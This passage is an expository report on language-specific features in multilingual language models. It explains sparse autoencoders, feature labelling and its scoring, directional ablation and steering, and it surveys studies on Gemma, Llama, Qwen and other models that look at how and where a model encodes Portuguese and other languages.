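# Language-specific features in multilingual language models, and effects their labels do not predict

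## Features, labels and interventions

Language-specific features are directions inside a multilingual language model that are strongly active on text in one language and almost inactive on the same content in other languages. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes internally, look for these directions in open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and give them names like "Portuguese" or "French". They remove or strengthen a feature while the model runs and measure how the output changes. The feature's name suggests what effect this should have. Whether it has other effects depends on what a feature is, where its name comes from, and what "removing" it does to the numbers inside the model.

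### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a single Arabic letter can take two tokens. A stack of layers then processes the vectors, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer processes text in the terms most interpretability work uses. Each token has one running vector, its residual stream. A layer reads this vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Within each layer, attention moves information from one token's stream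 to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Because of attention, a token that looks the same in many languages, such as a numeral or a surname, can carry information about the language around it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so changing the vector halfway through the model alters the input of every later layer.

### Why one neuron seldom has one meaning

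A single neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer's hidden activations, usually doesn't correspond to a language such as Portuguese. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic script was only a small part. Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

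Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation for the mixed neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference does little harm if each feature is absent most of the time. In their smallest demonstration, a network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it stored only the two most important. When they were absent 80% of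 the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of two features sharing a single number. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the shared number is h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder reads a positive h as f₁ and a negative h as f₂. It is wrong only when both features are present, which makes h 0 and happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, the decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder never accounts for more than 50%, however rare the features are. Languages suit this kind of sharing especially well because a stretch of text is seldom in two of them at once, as Bricken and colleagues note about their mixed-language neuron.

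Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe how training can also favour a polysemantic neuron because it lowers the model's cross-entropy loss (its average surprise at the actual next token). In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts its own next token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. In both cases, finding units with a single meaning requires looking at directions other than the neurons.

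### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding those directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. Researchers leave the language model as it is, run a great deal of text through it, save the vectors x from one layer, and train the SAE to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, apply SAEs to the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The standard form has two equations, an encoder and a linear decoder:

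f(x) = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

W, D, b and c are the numbers that training adjusts. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each entry of f(x) is zero or positive, and f(x) has many more entries than x. The decoder multiplies each column of D by the matching entry of f(x) and adds up the results:

x ≈ c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + f₃(x) d₃ + …

The column dᵢ is the direction of feature i and is the same for every token. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, which is its strength on a given token.

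Nothing in the two equations keeps the sum short. For that, training needs a penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, who worked mainly on the small models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to the total activation, so using a feature on a token lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues also hold every direction at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty, keep the K largest activations on each token and set the others to zero. In the SAEs that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features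 in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 60 features were active at a time, out of dictionaries of about 16,000 to 262,000.

The SAE receives no information about which language a text is in, and its training does not use what the model later does with x. So a feature could in principle reflect a regularity of the text that plays no part in the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility and test for it with interventions. The reconstruction is also imperfect and leaves out part of every vector.

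### How a feature gets its label

A feature comes out of training with a number but no description. For instance, feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B is active mostly on Chinese. Each layer has tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use another language model to find out what each one responds to. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labelled 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2 this way. For each feature they collected the 16 passages on which it was most active, marked the token where it fired, and asked GPT5-mini for a short description of what the marked tokens had in common.

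A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct label features from 40 passages each and varied how they picked the passages. Labels from the most active passages were short and specific but missed much of what the feature did at lower strength. Labels from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to convey much. Since labelling from the most active passages is common, the label "Portuguese" may describe a feature's strongest activations well but the rest poorly.

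Simulation, a method from OpenAI, tests a label by having a model read it and predict how active the feature will be on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation. Cunningham and colleagues report scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries, including 0.55 for words beginning with "w", 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references", and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". The negative score means that predicted activation tended to fall slightly as actual activation rose. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scorer picks out the passages on which the feature is active, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. Of the scores they compared with human ratings, fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

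I would not lean hard on such scores.

 

A feature's label may be good, but a high fuzzing score does not establish that. In fuzzing, a language model reads the label and judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their labels. The active passages there are cut around the strongest token, so that token is nearly always in the centre. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where chance is 0.5. The language models that read the label reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 if the marks on inactive passages are placed at random. Chen found no sign that the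 models used the position cue, though only a few items could have revealed it. Labels do carry information, but they leave a good deal unpredicted. On 49 features, with passages cut at random places, one commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) presents models trained to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, and some of their descriptions score higher than the existing labels in simulation. But simulation still measures how well a description predicts a feature's activations. A label of this kind describes the text on which the feature is active, and need not describe what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple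 description. Among the features they tested in that layer, those with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects on the output that were easier to describe.

### Removing and adding a direction

To learn what a feature does, researchers change it during the model's run. Let d be its direction, at length one, and let d·x be the inner product of d and x, which measures how far x extends along d. Directional ablation, the method Deng and colleagues use, subtracts from x its projection on d:

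x′ = x − (d·x) d

Afterwards d·x′ is zero, and the next layers find nothing along d until some layer writes there again. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + α d

The experimenter chooses α, and a negative value reverses the steering direction. The direction does not have to come from an SAE. Deng and colleagues also build steering vectors by subtracting the average activation on text in one language from the average on text in another.

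Bricken and colleagues ablate differently. They set the feature's activation to zero and leave the rest of the vector as it was:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) d

This looks like directional ablation under another name, and it would be if all the directions in the dictionary stood at right angles and the dictionary captured the whole of x. In superposition they do not. Write e for the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and put the SAE's sum into the inner product:

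d·x = fᵢ(x) + Σ fⱼ(x) (d·dⱼ) + d·(c + e)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. Shi and colleagues split a linear reading in the same way, into signal, cross-talk and residual. Setting the activation to zero takes out the signal alone. Directional ablation takes out everything along d, whichever feature put it there.

Suppose the Portuguese direction d₁ and another direction d₂ have an inner product of 0.2, and that on some English token the Portuguese feature is inactive while the other feature has activation 10. Ignoring c and e, d₁·x is 2. Setting the Portuguese activation to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. Directional ablation subtracts 2d₁, which lowers a reading along d₂ from 10 to 9.6. If the inner product were −0.2, ablation would add 2d₁ instead. The disturbance is small, but it can occur on any token, in any language. Steering is even less selective,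 since it adds the same αd whether or not the feature is relevant to the token. Overlap is thus one possible source of side effects, and a result obtained with one of these methods may not hold for another.

### What "Portuguese" could mean

A feature labeled "Portuguese" may be active because the text is in Portuguese, because the text is about Portugal or Brazil, in whatever language, or because the model is about to write Portuguese.

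In ordinary text, the language, the subject and the language of the next word rarely vary independently. A report in a Brazilian newspaper is in Portuguese, is about Brazil, and continues with another Portuguese word, so a labelling model that sees 16 such reports cannot tell which of these activates the feature. Unusual texts can separate them, such as an English encyclopaedia article about Lisbon, a recipe for kimchi in Portuguese, or an English request for a Portuguese translation, cut off just before the translation begins.

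Flores-200 contains the same sentences in 200 languages, so a feature that is active only on the Portuguese versions cannot be following the topic. But the next word of a Portuguese sentence is normally Portuguese too, so Flores-200 cannot be used to distinguish a feature that tracks the language of the text from one that tracks the language the model is about to produce. A test with mixed sentences by Deng and colleagues has the same limit. In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature became more active on a French or Korean noun when Spanish text came before it. This rules out a feature that merely recognises Spanish words, but it fits a feature that registers Spanish surroundings and one that prepares for more Spanish equally well.

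Only an intervention can show how a feature affects a model's output. In one early case, the effect matched what the feature's inputs suggested. Bricken and colleagues found a feature in their one-layer model that responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the feature's activation to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers gave results consistent with this interpretation. The label "Arabic" would still have been slightly wrong as the name of a language, because the feature also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. A feature in a one-layer model also has little room to affect the output indirectly, unlike a feature in the larger models.

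The label "Portuguese" could mean several things, and each meaning predicts a different effect of ablating the feature. If the feature detects the language of the text, ablation should raise the loss on Portuguese text but not on English text about Brazil. If it detects the topic, the model should do worse on English questions about Brazilian history. If it prepares output in Portuguese, the model should still understand a question in Portuguese but answer it in another language. None of these meanings predicts a change in English arithmetic or in translation from German to French. This report searches experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models for changes of that sort, which the labels do not predict.

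## How a model comes to have features for single languages

Training adjusts a language model to predict the next token, which depends on both the text's meaning and its language. The sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" continues with "big" or "large" in English, and its translations continue with "grand" in French and "grande" in Portuguese. A model could store the relation between small and large separately for each language, or store it once and use it for all of them. If it stores the relation once, it needs a separate signal for the language, because the meaning alone doesn't determine the word. Features with labels such as "Portuguese" may be that signal.

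### Why shared meaning needs a language signal

Sharing knowledge across languages reduces how much a model has to store, as a rough count shows. Suppose a model has to cover 10 languages, 1,000 concepts and 20 relations between concepts, such as opposite and synonym. Storing the relations separately for each language would take 10 × 1,000 × 20 = 200,000 associations. A model that converts words into shared concepts, applies the relation to those concepts and converts the result back into a word needs 20,000 associations for the relations and 10,000 for each of the two conversions, or 40,000 in all. Real models don't store knowledge in such tidy units, but they have a limited number of weights, and sharing frees some of them for other uses.

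The next word depends on the language as well as on the shared concept "large". Suppose English, French and Portuguese are equally common and each has one word for the concept. A model that has computed the concept but not the language does best by giving each of the three words a probability of one third, for a cross-entropy loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the model also reliably identified the language, the loss would fall to zero.

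If 90% of the text is English, 5% is French and 5% is Portuguese, the best prediction without a language signal gives "big" a probability of 90%. The loss is then 0.11 on English text and 3.0 on text in the other two languages. A language signal still helps, but three quarters of the gain comes from the 10% of text that is not English. Such a model can do fairly well by treating English as the default and marking text that is in another language.

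An SAE also picks up language signals easily, since a signal for Portuguese, for example, is useful on nearly every token of a Portuguese text and on no token of an English one. Other language-specific features reflect words or grammar that only one language has. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, an SAE study of a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages, describes a feature for the Javanese relative pronoun "sing" and another for Nepali verb endings.

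### The opposite of "small" in English, French and Portuguese

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model, completes this prompt in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features approximate the outputs of the model's MLPs rather than rewrite a vector. This let them estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the predicted word. They did not test Portuguese, but if it works like their three languages, the computation goes as follows:

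1. In the first layers, the model combines the pieces of longer words such as "contraire". The words "small", "petit" and "pequeno" activate the same features for small size.
2. Also in the first layers, features at the last token, an opening quotation mark, register the language. In French, one such feature is active on opening quotation marks in French text.
3. In the middle layers, features for opposites become active at the last token. They change which earlier tokens the attention heads read from, and features for "large" become active as a result.
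4. In the last layers, the "large" features and the language features together raise the score of "big", "grand" or "grande".

To check this account, the Anthropic team replaced one set of features at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, even though the synonym features came from an English prompt. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features in the early layers changed the language of the answer and preserved the rest of the computation.

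The interventions were strong. The team set the synonym features to six times their natural activation, and the switch happened at about four times. The prompts also shared less than the list suggests. Of 27 features in the shared parts of the computation, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified graphs for all three.

A broader test in the Transformer Circuits Thread study compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, the team counted the features active on both versions of a paragraph and divided by the number active on either. They compared the result with the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs, since some features are active on almost any text. Features near the start and end of the model were highly language-specific, and those in the middle were much more often shared. The proportion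 of shared features was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. In its plain-language summary of the work, Anthropic concludes that sharing grows with scale.

The "large" features still acted more directly on English words than on words in other languages, which depended more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. This is close to the result expected from the calculation with 90% English text.

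### Shared grammar in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B

Models also share features for grammar across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They used sentences in those 23 languages with grammatical annotations for every word. For each grammatical concept in each language, such as gender in French, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the residual stream at layer 16. For each probe, they then kept the 32 SAE features at that layer with the largest estimated influence on it.

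The lists for two different languages shared up to 50% of their combined distinct features, or about 21 of the 32 features on each list. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama-3-8B as in Aya-23-8B for most concepts, so a model does not need balanced training data to develop shared grammar features.

Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features and measured the probes again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Ablating all multilingual features in Llama-3-8B lowered the probes' average performance to 61%. Ablating only the top quarter, ranked mainly by the number of languages in which they mattered, lowered it to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop.

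However, a probe is a classifier the researchers built themselves, and the model may use different features when it generates text. To test this, they had Llama-3-8B translate among English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and seldom changed other grammatical properties. They chose the features by hand and had to tune the strength for different concepts and languages, and some outputs were nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

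Even these grammar features did not always represent a single concept. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical values. This overlap makes sense because a pronoun such as the French "il" is both masculine and singular. But ablating a feature labeled "singular" might also affect how the model handles gender.

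### Where the output language becomes fixed

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) located where a model determines its output language, without relying on an SAE. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the residual stream vector of the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time, and let the model continue. As controls, they substituted the vector from a different sentence or the average vector over all successful runs, or added the average difference between successful and failing runs to the existing vector.

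In Gemma 3 4B, copying the vector had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English whenever the successful run had translated into English, regardless of which sentence the vector came from. The gain in chrF++, a translation score that counts matching sequences of characters and words, rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the right sentence's vector and from 7.8 to 28.5 with another sentence's. The right vector did better only from layer 17, where its gain was 36.1, compared with 31.8 for the other. In a reading test with four possible answers, the right vector raised accuracy from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while a vector from another question left it near chance. When the successful run had translated into a language other than English, most switches happened at layers 22 to 24.

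Qian and Scherrer found the same order in all three of their models. The table gives the layer at which each effect begins. The last column is based on two pairs of closely related languages.

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

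The separation is less sharp in Llama-3.1-8B, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13. The experiment shows only the effect of copying the last token's vector. Before layer 15, information about the language may be in the vectors of other tokens, which the copying does not change.

The same team tried and failed to reproduce the switch to English in Gemma 3 4B with SAE features. They chose three to seven features per layer, checked by hand that these matched the languages, then removed those for the original language and added those for English. At most 5% of the outputs were in English, no more than without any intervention. With the right sentence's full vector and with two of the controls, 76% to 97% of the outputs were in English.

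At layers 24 and 25, fifty features accounted for over 90% of the difference between the average vectors for Swedish and Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian. However, changing these features did not change the output language, and copying the whole vector rarely did. A feature can therefore track a language accurately without giving researchers control over the output language at the token where they intervene.

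Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for the neurons that move a vector between a language's own region and the shared one. They studied LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B, and the figures here are for LLaMA3-8B. They represented each language's region by the average vector of its sentences, and the shared region by the average vector of English sentences and their translations. A neuron scored highly if adding its output brought the vector closer to the target region's average. They searched layers 1 to 20 for inbound neurons, which move vectors into the shared region, and layers 21 to 32 for outbound neurons, which move them towards a language's own region.

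Most of the outbound neurons were in the final layer, and their activity was clearly related to the language of the text. The inbound neurons were hardly language-specific, except those for Japanese. This suggests why language-specific units are common near the output. Vectors from every language have to reach the same shared region, then move from it to a different region for each language.

Switching off the top 1,000 inbound neurons, 0.2% of the total, made the model worse at answering questions. On questions it had answered reasonably well, the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 0.41 in Dutch and 0.49 in Italian, from 0.64 in both. It fell by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04.

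Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the model needs these neurons to reach the shared region and reason there, but the results across languages fit this poorly. Dutch and Italian are close to English in the model's early layers, and their vectors kept more of their similarity to English when the neurons were off, yet their scores fell the most. Perhaps some of these neurons also have other functions that question answering depends on. Asking the same questions in English with the "Dutch" neurons off would help test this.

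### Early, middle and late layers compared

Most of this evidence points to shared meaning in the middle layers and language-specific processing towards the end. Tezuka and Inoue's division is weaker evidence than it looks, because they decided in advance which layers to search for each type of neuron. They also assumed that the shared region centres on English, which their method could not have disproved. Qian and Scherrer used patching, which depends on neither assumption, and found that the final choice of language occurs between 71% and 88% of the way through the model.

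Studies disagree about the early layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had mostly language-specific features there. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same in small models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. But *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* (2025), which applies SAEs to Gemma 2 2B with the same five languages, reports mostly shared features in the early layers and a mixture of shared and language-specific ones in the middle. Different models or different dictionaries could explain the disagreement, but nobody has yet run both methods on one model.

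Results from Haiku and Gemma 3 4B also appear to conflict. Changing early features at the last token altered the output language in Haiku, but copying the whole last-token vector at an early layer in Gemma 3 4B did not. This may be because Qian and Scherrer's prompts for Gemma contained five example translations, so later layers could recover the language from hundreds of other tokens. The Haiku prompt was a single short sentence with few other cues.

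### What Portuguese shares with Spanish

None of these studies measured how many language features Portuguese and Spanish share, but results for other pairs suggest what to expect. In LLaMA3-8B, Tezuka and Inoue's inbound neurons overlapped by 0.75 (1 means identical sets) for Dutch and Italian, 0.51 for Japanese and Korean, and 0.39 for Japanese and Dutch. The overlaps for outbound neurons were 0.51, 0.37 and 0.23, in the same order.

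In Gemma 3 4B, copying the last token's vector switched at most 12% of outputs from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, compared with 44% from Khmer to Chinese. This vector therefore seems to carry little information that separates closely related languages. For Portuguese and Spanish, such information would often be unnecessary because the correct answer can be the same word in both, such as "grande" for the opposite of "small".

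Cohere Labs classified the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 28 of 36 in Tiny Aya. About 76% were universal, 6% belonged to one script and 1.4% to one language, and 40 of the 61 languages had at most one feature of their own. To count as language-specific, a feature needed at least 60% of its activity in a single language, after weighting all languages equally. A feature equally active on Portuguese and Spanish has at most 50% of its activity in either, so it doesn't count as specific to Portuguese, even if it helps the model produce Portuguese. This rule is part of the reason so few features count as language-specific, and other ways of selecting them will give different counts.

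### What the balance of the training data changes

Harrasse and colleagues trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. To measure how widely a feature is shared, they computed the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the fraction of the feature's active passages that are in each language. This is 0 for a feature active in only one language and about 1.61 for one active equally in all five. In all four models, entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output.

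Near the output, a few features for each language were active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. Switching off one language's features and adding another's moved words in the new language up the model's ranking, but getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, both in models trained for the study and in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. English seems to need fewer features to mark it because it is the default.

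Dominance may also affect how strongly sharing between languages depends on their similarity. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained small bilingual models with English as the second language and 15 different first languages. The overlap across languages in the neurons important for English grammar depended on how syntactically close the first language was to English. This dependence was stronger when the models had trained more on the first language before starting English.

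A model can perform poorly in a language even when it has shared features, as Gemma 2 2B did in Arabic. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* tested the model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". It attributes the weak results in Arabic to the small number of features that Arabic text activates and to the tokenizer, which breaks Arabic words into many pieces. Steering, especially in the early layers, moved the Arabic vectors towards the region that the languages share and improved performance.

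Findings by Harrasse and colleagues support the tokenizer explanation. Even with a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of all five languages, their models used the layers up to layer 3 to reassemble Arabic words. The mix of languages in the training data also mattered. When asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English data lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. The group appeared in the model trained on 50% English data, and adding it to the 90% model restored the correct answer.

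The number of active features is a less convincing explanation. In Tiny Aya, an average token activates about 645 features in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati, and these counts are only weakly related to how finely the tokenizer splits each language. English has one of the lower counts, so a low count alone does not indicate poor processing. In 30 of the model's Thai outputs, the activity of Thai features was unrelated to quality, but a sample this small could miss a weak relation.

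### Could the SAE be producing the language features?

An SAE learns its dictionary from its own training text, which may contain languages in different proportions than the model's training text. The SAE's training text and the size of its dictionary could be why some language-specific features exist, or at least why they have the boundaries they do.

The loss function from the previous section shows how this might happen. Suppose that on a share q of the SAE's training tokens, the vectors have an extra component of length m in some direction. Counting both the squared error and the penalty, a feature for that direction with activation a lowers the average loss by q(2ma − a² − λa). This reduction is largest when a = m − λ/2, where it equals q(m − λ/2)².

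Suppose that λ = 2, 1% of the tokens are Portuguese, and nearly all the rest are English. Representing a component of length 10 that is present on all Portuguese text lowers the average loss by 0.81. Representing a component of length 3 for a point of Portuguese grammar, present on a tenth of the Portuguese tokens, lowers it by 0.004. A similar component for English grammar, present on a tenth of the English tokens, lowers it by about 0.4. If the dictionary has limited room, it will therefore have one broad feature for Portuguese and many narrow ones for English. The broad feature still reflects something in the model, but a different SAE might divide the same activity into many features with narrower labels.

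Several results show that the SAE affects which features are found. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs mainly on English text. They replaced the model's real vector with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive ability remained, on a scale from 0 (equivalent to deleting the vector) to 1 (no loss). The Llama-3-8B SAE scored 0.93 in English but 0.81 in Chinese. An SAE trained this way was less likely to learn features specific to Chinese, so the overlap between languages may look larger than it is.

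In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, the SAE for Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the last-token vectors with a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 for the one for Llama-3.1-8B. They found no feature exclusive to a language in Llama, but this may reflect the SAE more than the model. The counting method also affects the results. Before Cohere Labs gave each language equal weight, Irish had 752 of Tiny Aya's 941 language-specific features, because Irish tokens activate so many features. After the correction, it had 93 of 226. The SAE's training text also lacked six African languages, so the low count for African languages is weak evidence about the model.

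SAEs probably do not create the language signal from nothing. Experiments with patching and transfer neurons show language-dependent processing without using an SAE, and Harrasse and colleagues found language features with transcoders trained on equal amounts of each language. The number of features for each language, and how much each one covers, are much less certain.

Training many SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with different language mixtures, dictionary sizes and random starting points, could show whether a Portuguese feature reflects a single signal in the model or depends on the SAE. Researchers have begun to train SAEs on multilingual text for steering, which supplies part of the comparison. If the feature reflects a single signal, nearly the same direction should appear in most of the dictionaries. If it depends on the SAE, it should split, merge with a Spanish feature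 or disappear as the mixture and size change. Some splitting may happen in either case, because a narrow feature in a larger dictionary can absorb part of a broad one's role. Recurrence alone would not establish a single signal, since SAEs with similar training could all make the same mistake. Ablating the recurring feature should also have the same effects on Portuguese, Spanish and English whichever SAE it came from.

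## Finding features for Portuguese and nine other languages

An SAE's dictionary for a single layer holds tens of thousands of features, so finding the Portuguese one requires a selection rule. Deng and colleagues compared how active each feature was on the same sentences in ten languages: Portuguese, Spanish, French, English, Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They took the sentences from Flores-200, a set of parallel texts, so the topic was the same in every language.

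Deng and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs that other groups had released for each layer's residual stream. None of these SAEs was trained on curated multilingual text, which they list as a limitation.

### The monolinguality score

For a given feature and language, let μ be the feature's mean activation on text in that language, and γ the average of its mean activations in the other nine. The score is

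ν = μ − γ

Deng and colleagues computed ν from 100 sentences per language, ranked the features in each layer by it, and treated the top ones as language-specific. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the four highest-ranked features for each language scored well above a random feature, whose mean activation was close to zero. In most languages one feature scored far higher than the rest, though in some the second was also strong. Deng and colleagues left English out of the later experiments because it is the main language of most models and often behaves differently.

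The score works less well for closely related languages. The mean activations in this table are invented.

| Feature | Portuguese | Spanish | French | Each of the other seven | Score for Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 11.3 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 15.0 |

For feature A, γ is (5 + 1)/9, or about 0.7, so ν is 11.3. Feature A therefore ranks above feature B, even though B is active only on Portuguese and A is also moderately active on Spanish. A's score for Spanish is 5 − (12 + 1)/9, or about 3.6. That could also put it among the top Spanish features if Spanish has only one strong feature of its own. This happens because γ is an average over nine languages, so a feature equally active on Portuguese and Spanish, and on no others, loses only a ninth of its mean activation in either score.

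Feature C is active on everything and only a third stronger on Portuguese, but it gets the highest score because ν is a difference in raw activation and C's activations are large. Subtracting the highest of the other nine means, instead of their average, would lower A's score to 7 and leave B's at 11, but ruling out C would require a ratio of activations instead of a difference. The rule also misses features that are selective but rarely active. For example, a feature for a Portuguese verb form that occurs on one token in a hundred, with an activation of 10, has a mean of only 0.1.

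### A Spanish sentence with a French noun

Deng and colleagues tested whether these features do more than recognise Portuguese or Spanish words. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. One of their English sentences ends "especially enjoyed the galería". They measured how strongly the language features activated on the noun, both with the rest of the sentence before it and on its own.

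In Gemma 2 2B, a Spanish sentence strengthened the Spanish feature on French and Korean nouns, though it remained weaker there than on Spanish nouns. The Spanish sentence also weakened the French and Korean features, which were strong on nouns of their own language when those nouns stood alone. Both changes were greater in the deeper layers, and greater for French nouns than for Korean ones. The results followed the same patterns for Japanese and Thai sentences and for the other two models.

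Ablating the Spanish feature can therefore affect a borrowed word in the middle of a Spanish paragraph. Deng and colleagues also suggest that the model treats the foreign noun as if it were Spanish, but testing this would need another experiment, because a change in a feature's activation doesn't show how later layers use it. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference between French and Korean to the similarity of French and Spanish. Spelling may explain part of the difference, since "galerie" looks much more like "galería" than any Korean word does.

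### Ablating the top two features

Deng and colleagues then ablated the two highest-ranked features for a language, one layer at a time. They used directional ablation, which removes the part of the model's activations that lies along a feature's direction, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss on text in that language and in the others. In all three models, the loss rose far more in the target language, though the size of the increase varied a good deal between layers. They conclude that ablating these features can take away a model's ability in one language only.

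Their more detailed test on French complicates that conclusion. In Gemma 2 2B, they ablated the top French feature, the second-ranked one, and both together, and measured the loss on French, Spanish and Japanese text. The loss on Japanese hardly changed in any layer. In some layers, ablating both features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the two separate increases. The joint effect on Spanish was about equal to the sum, though that sum was large in some layers.

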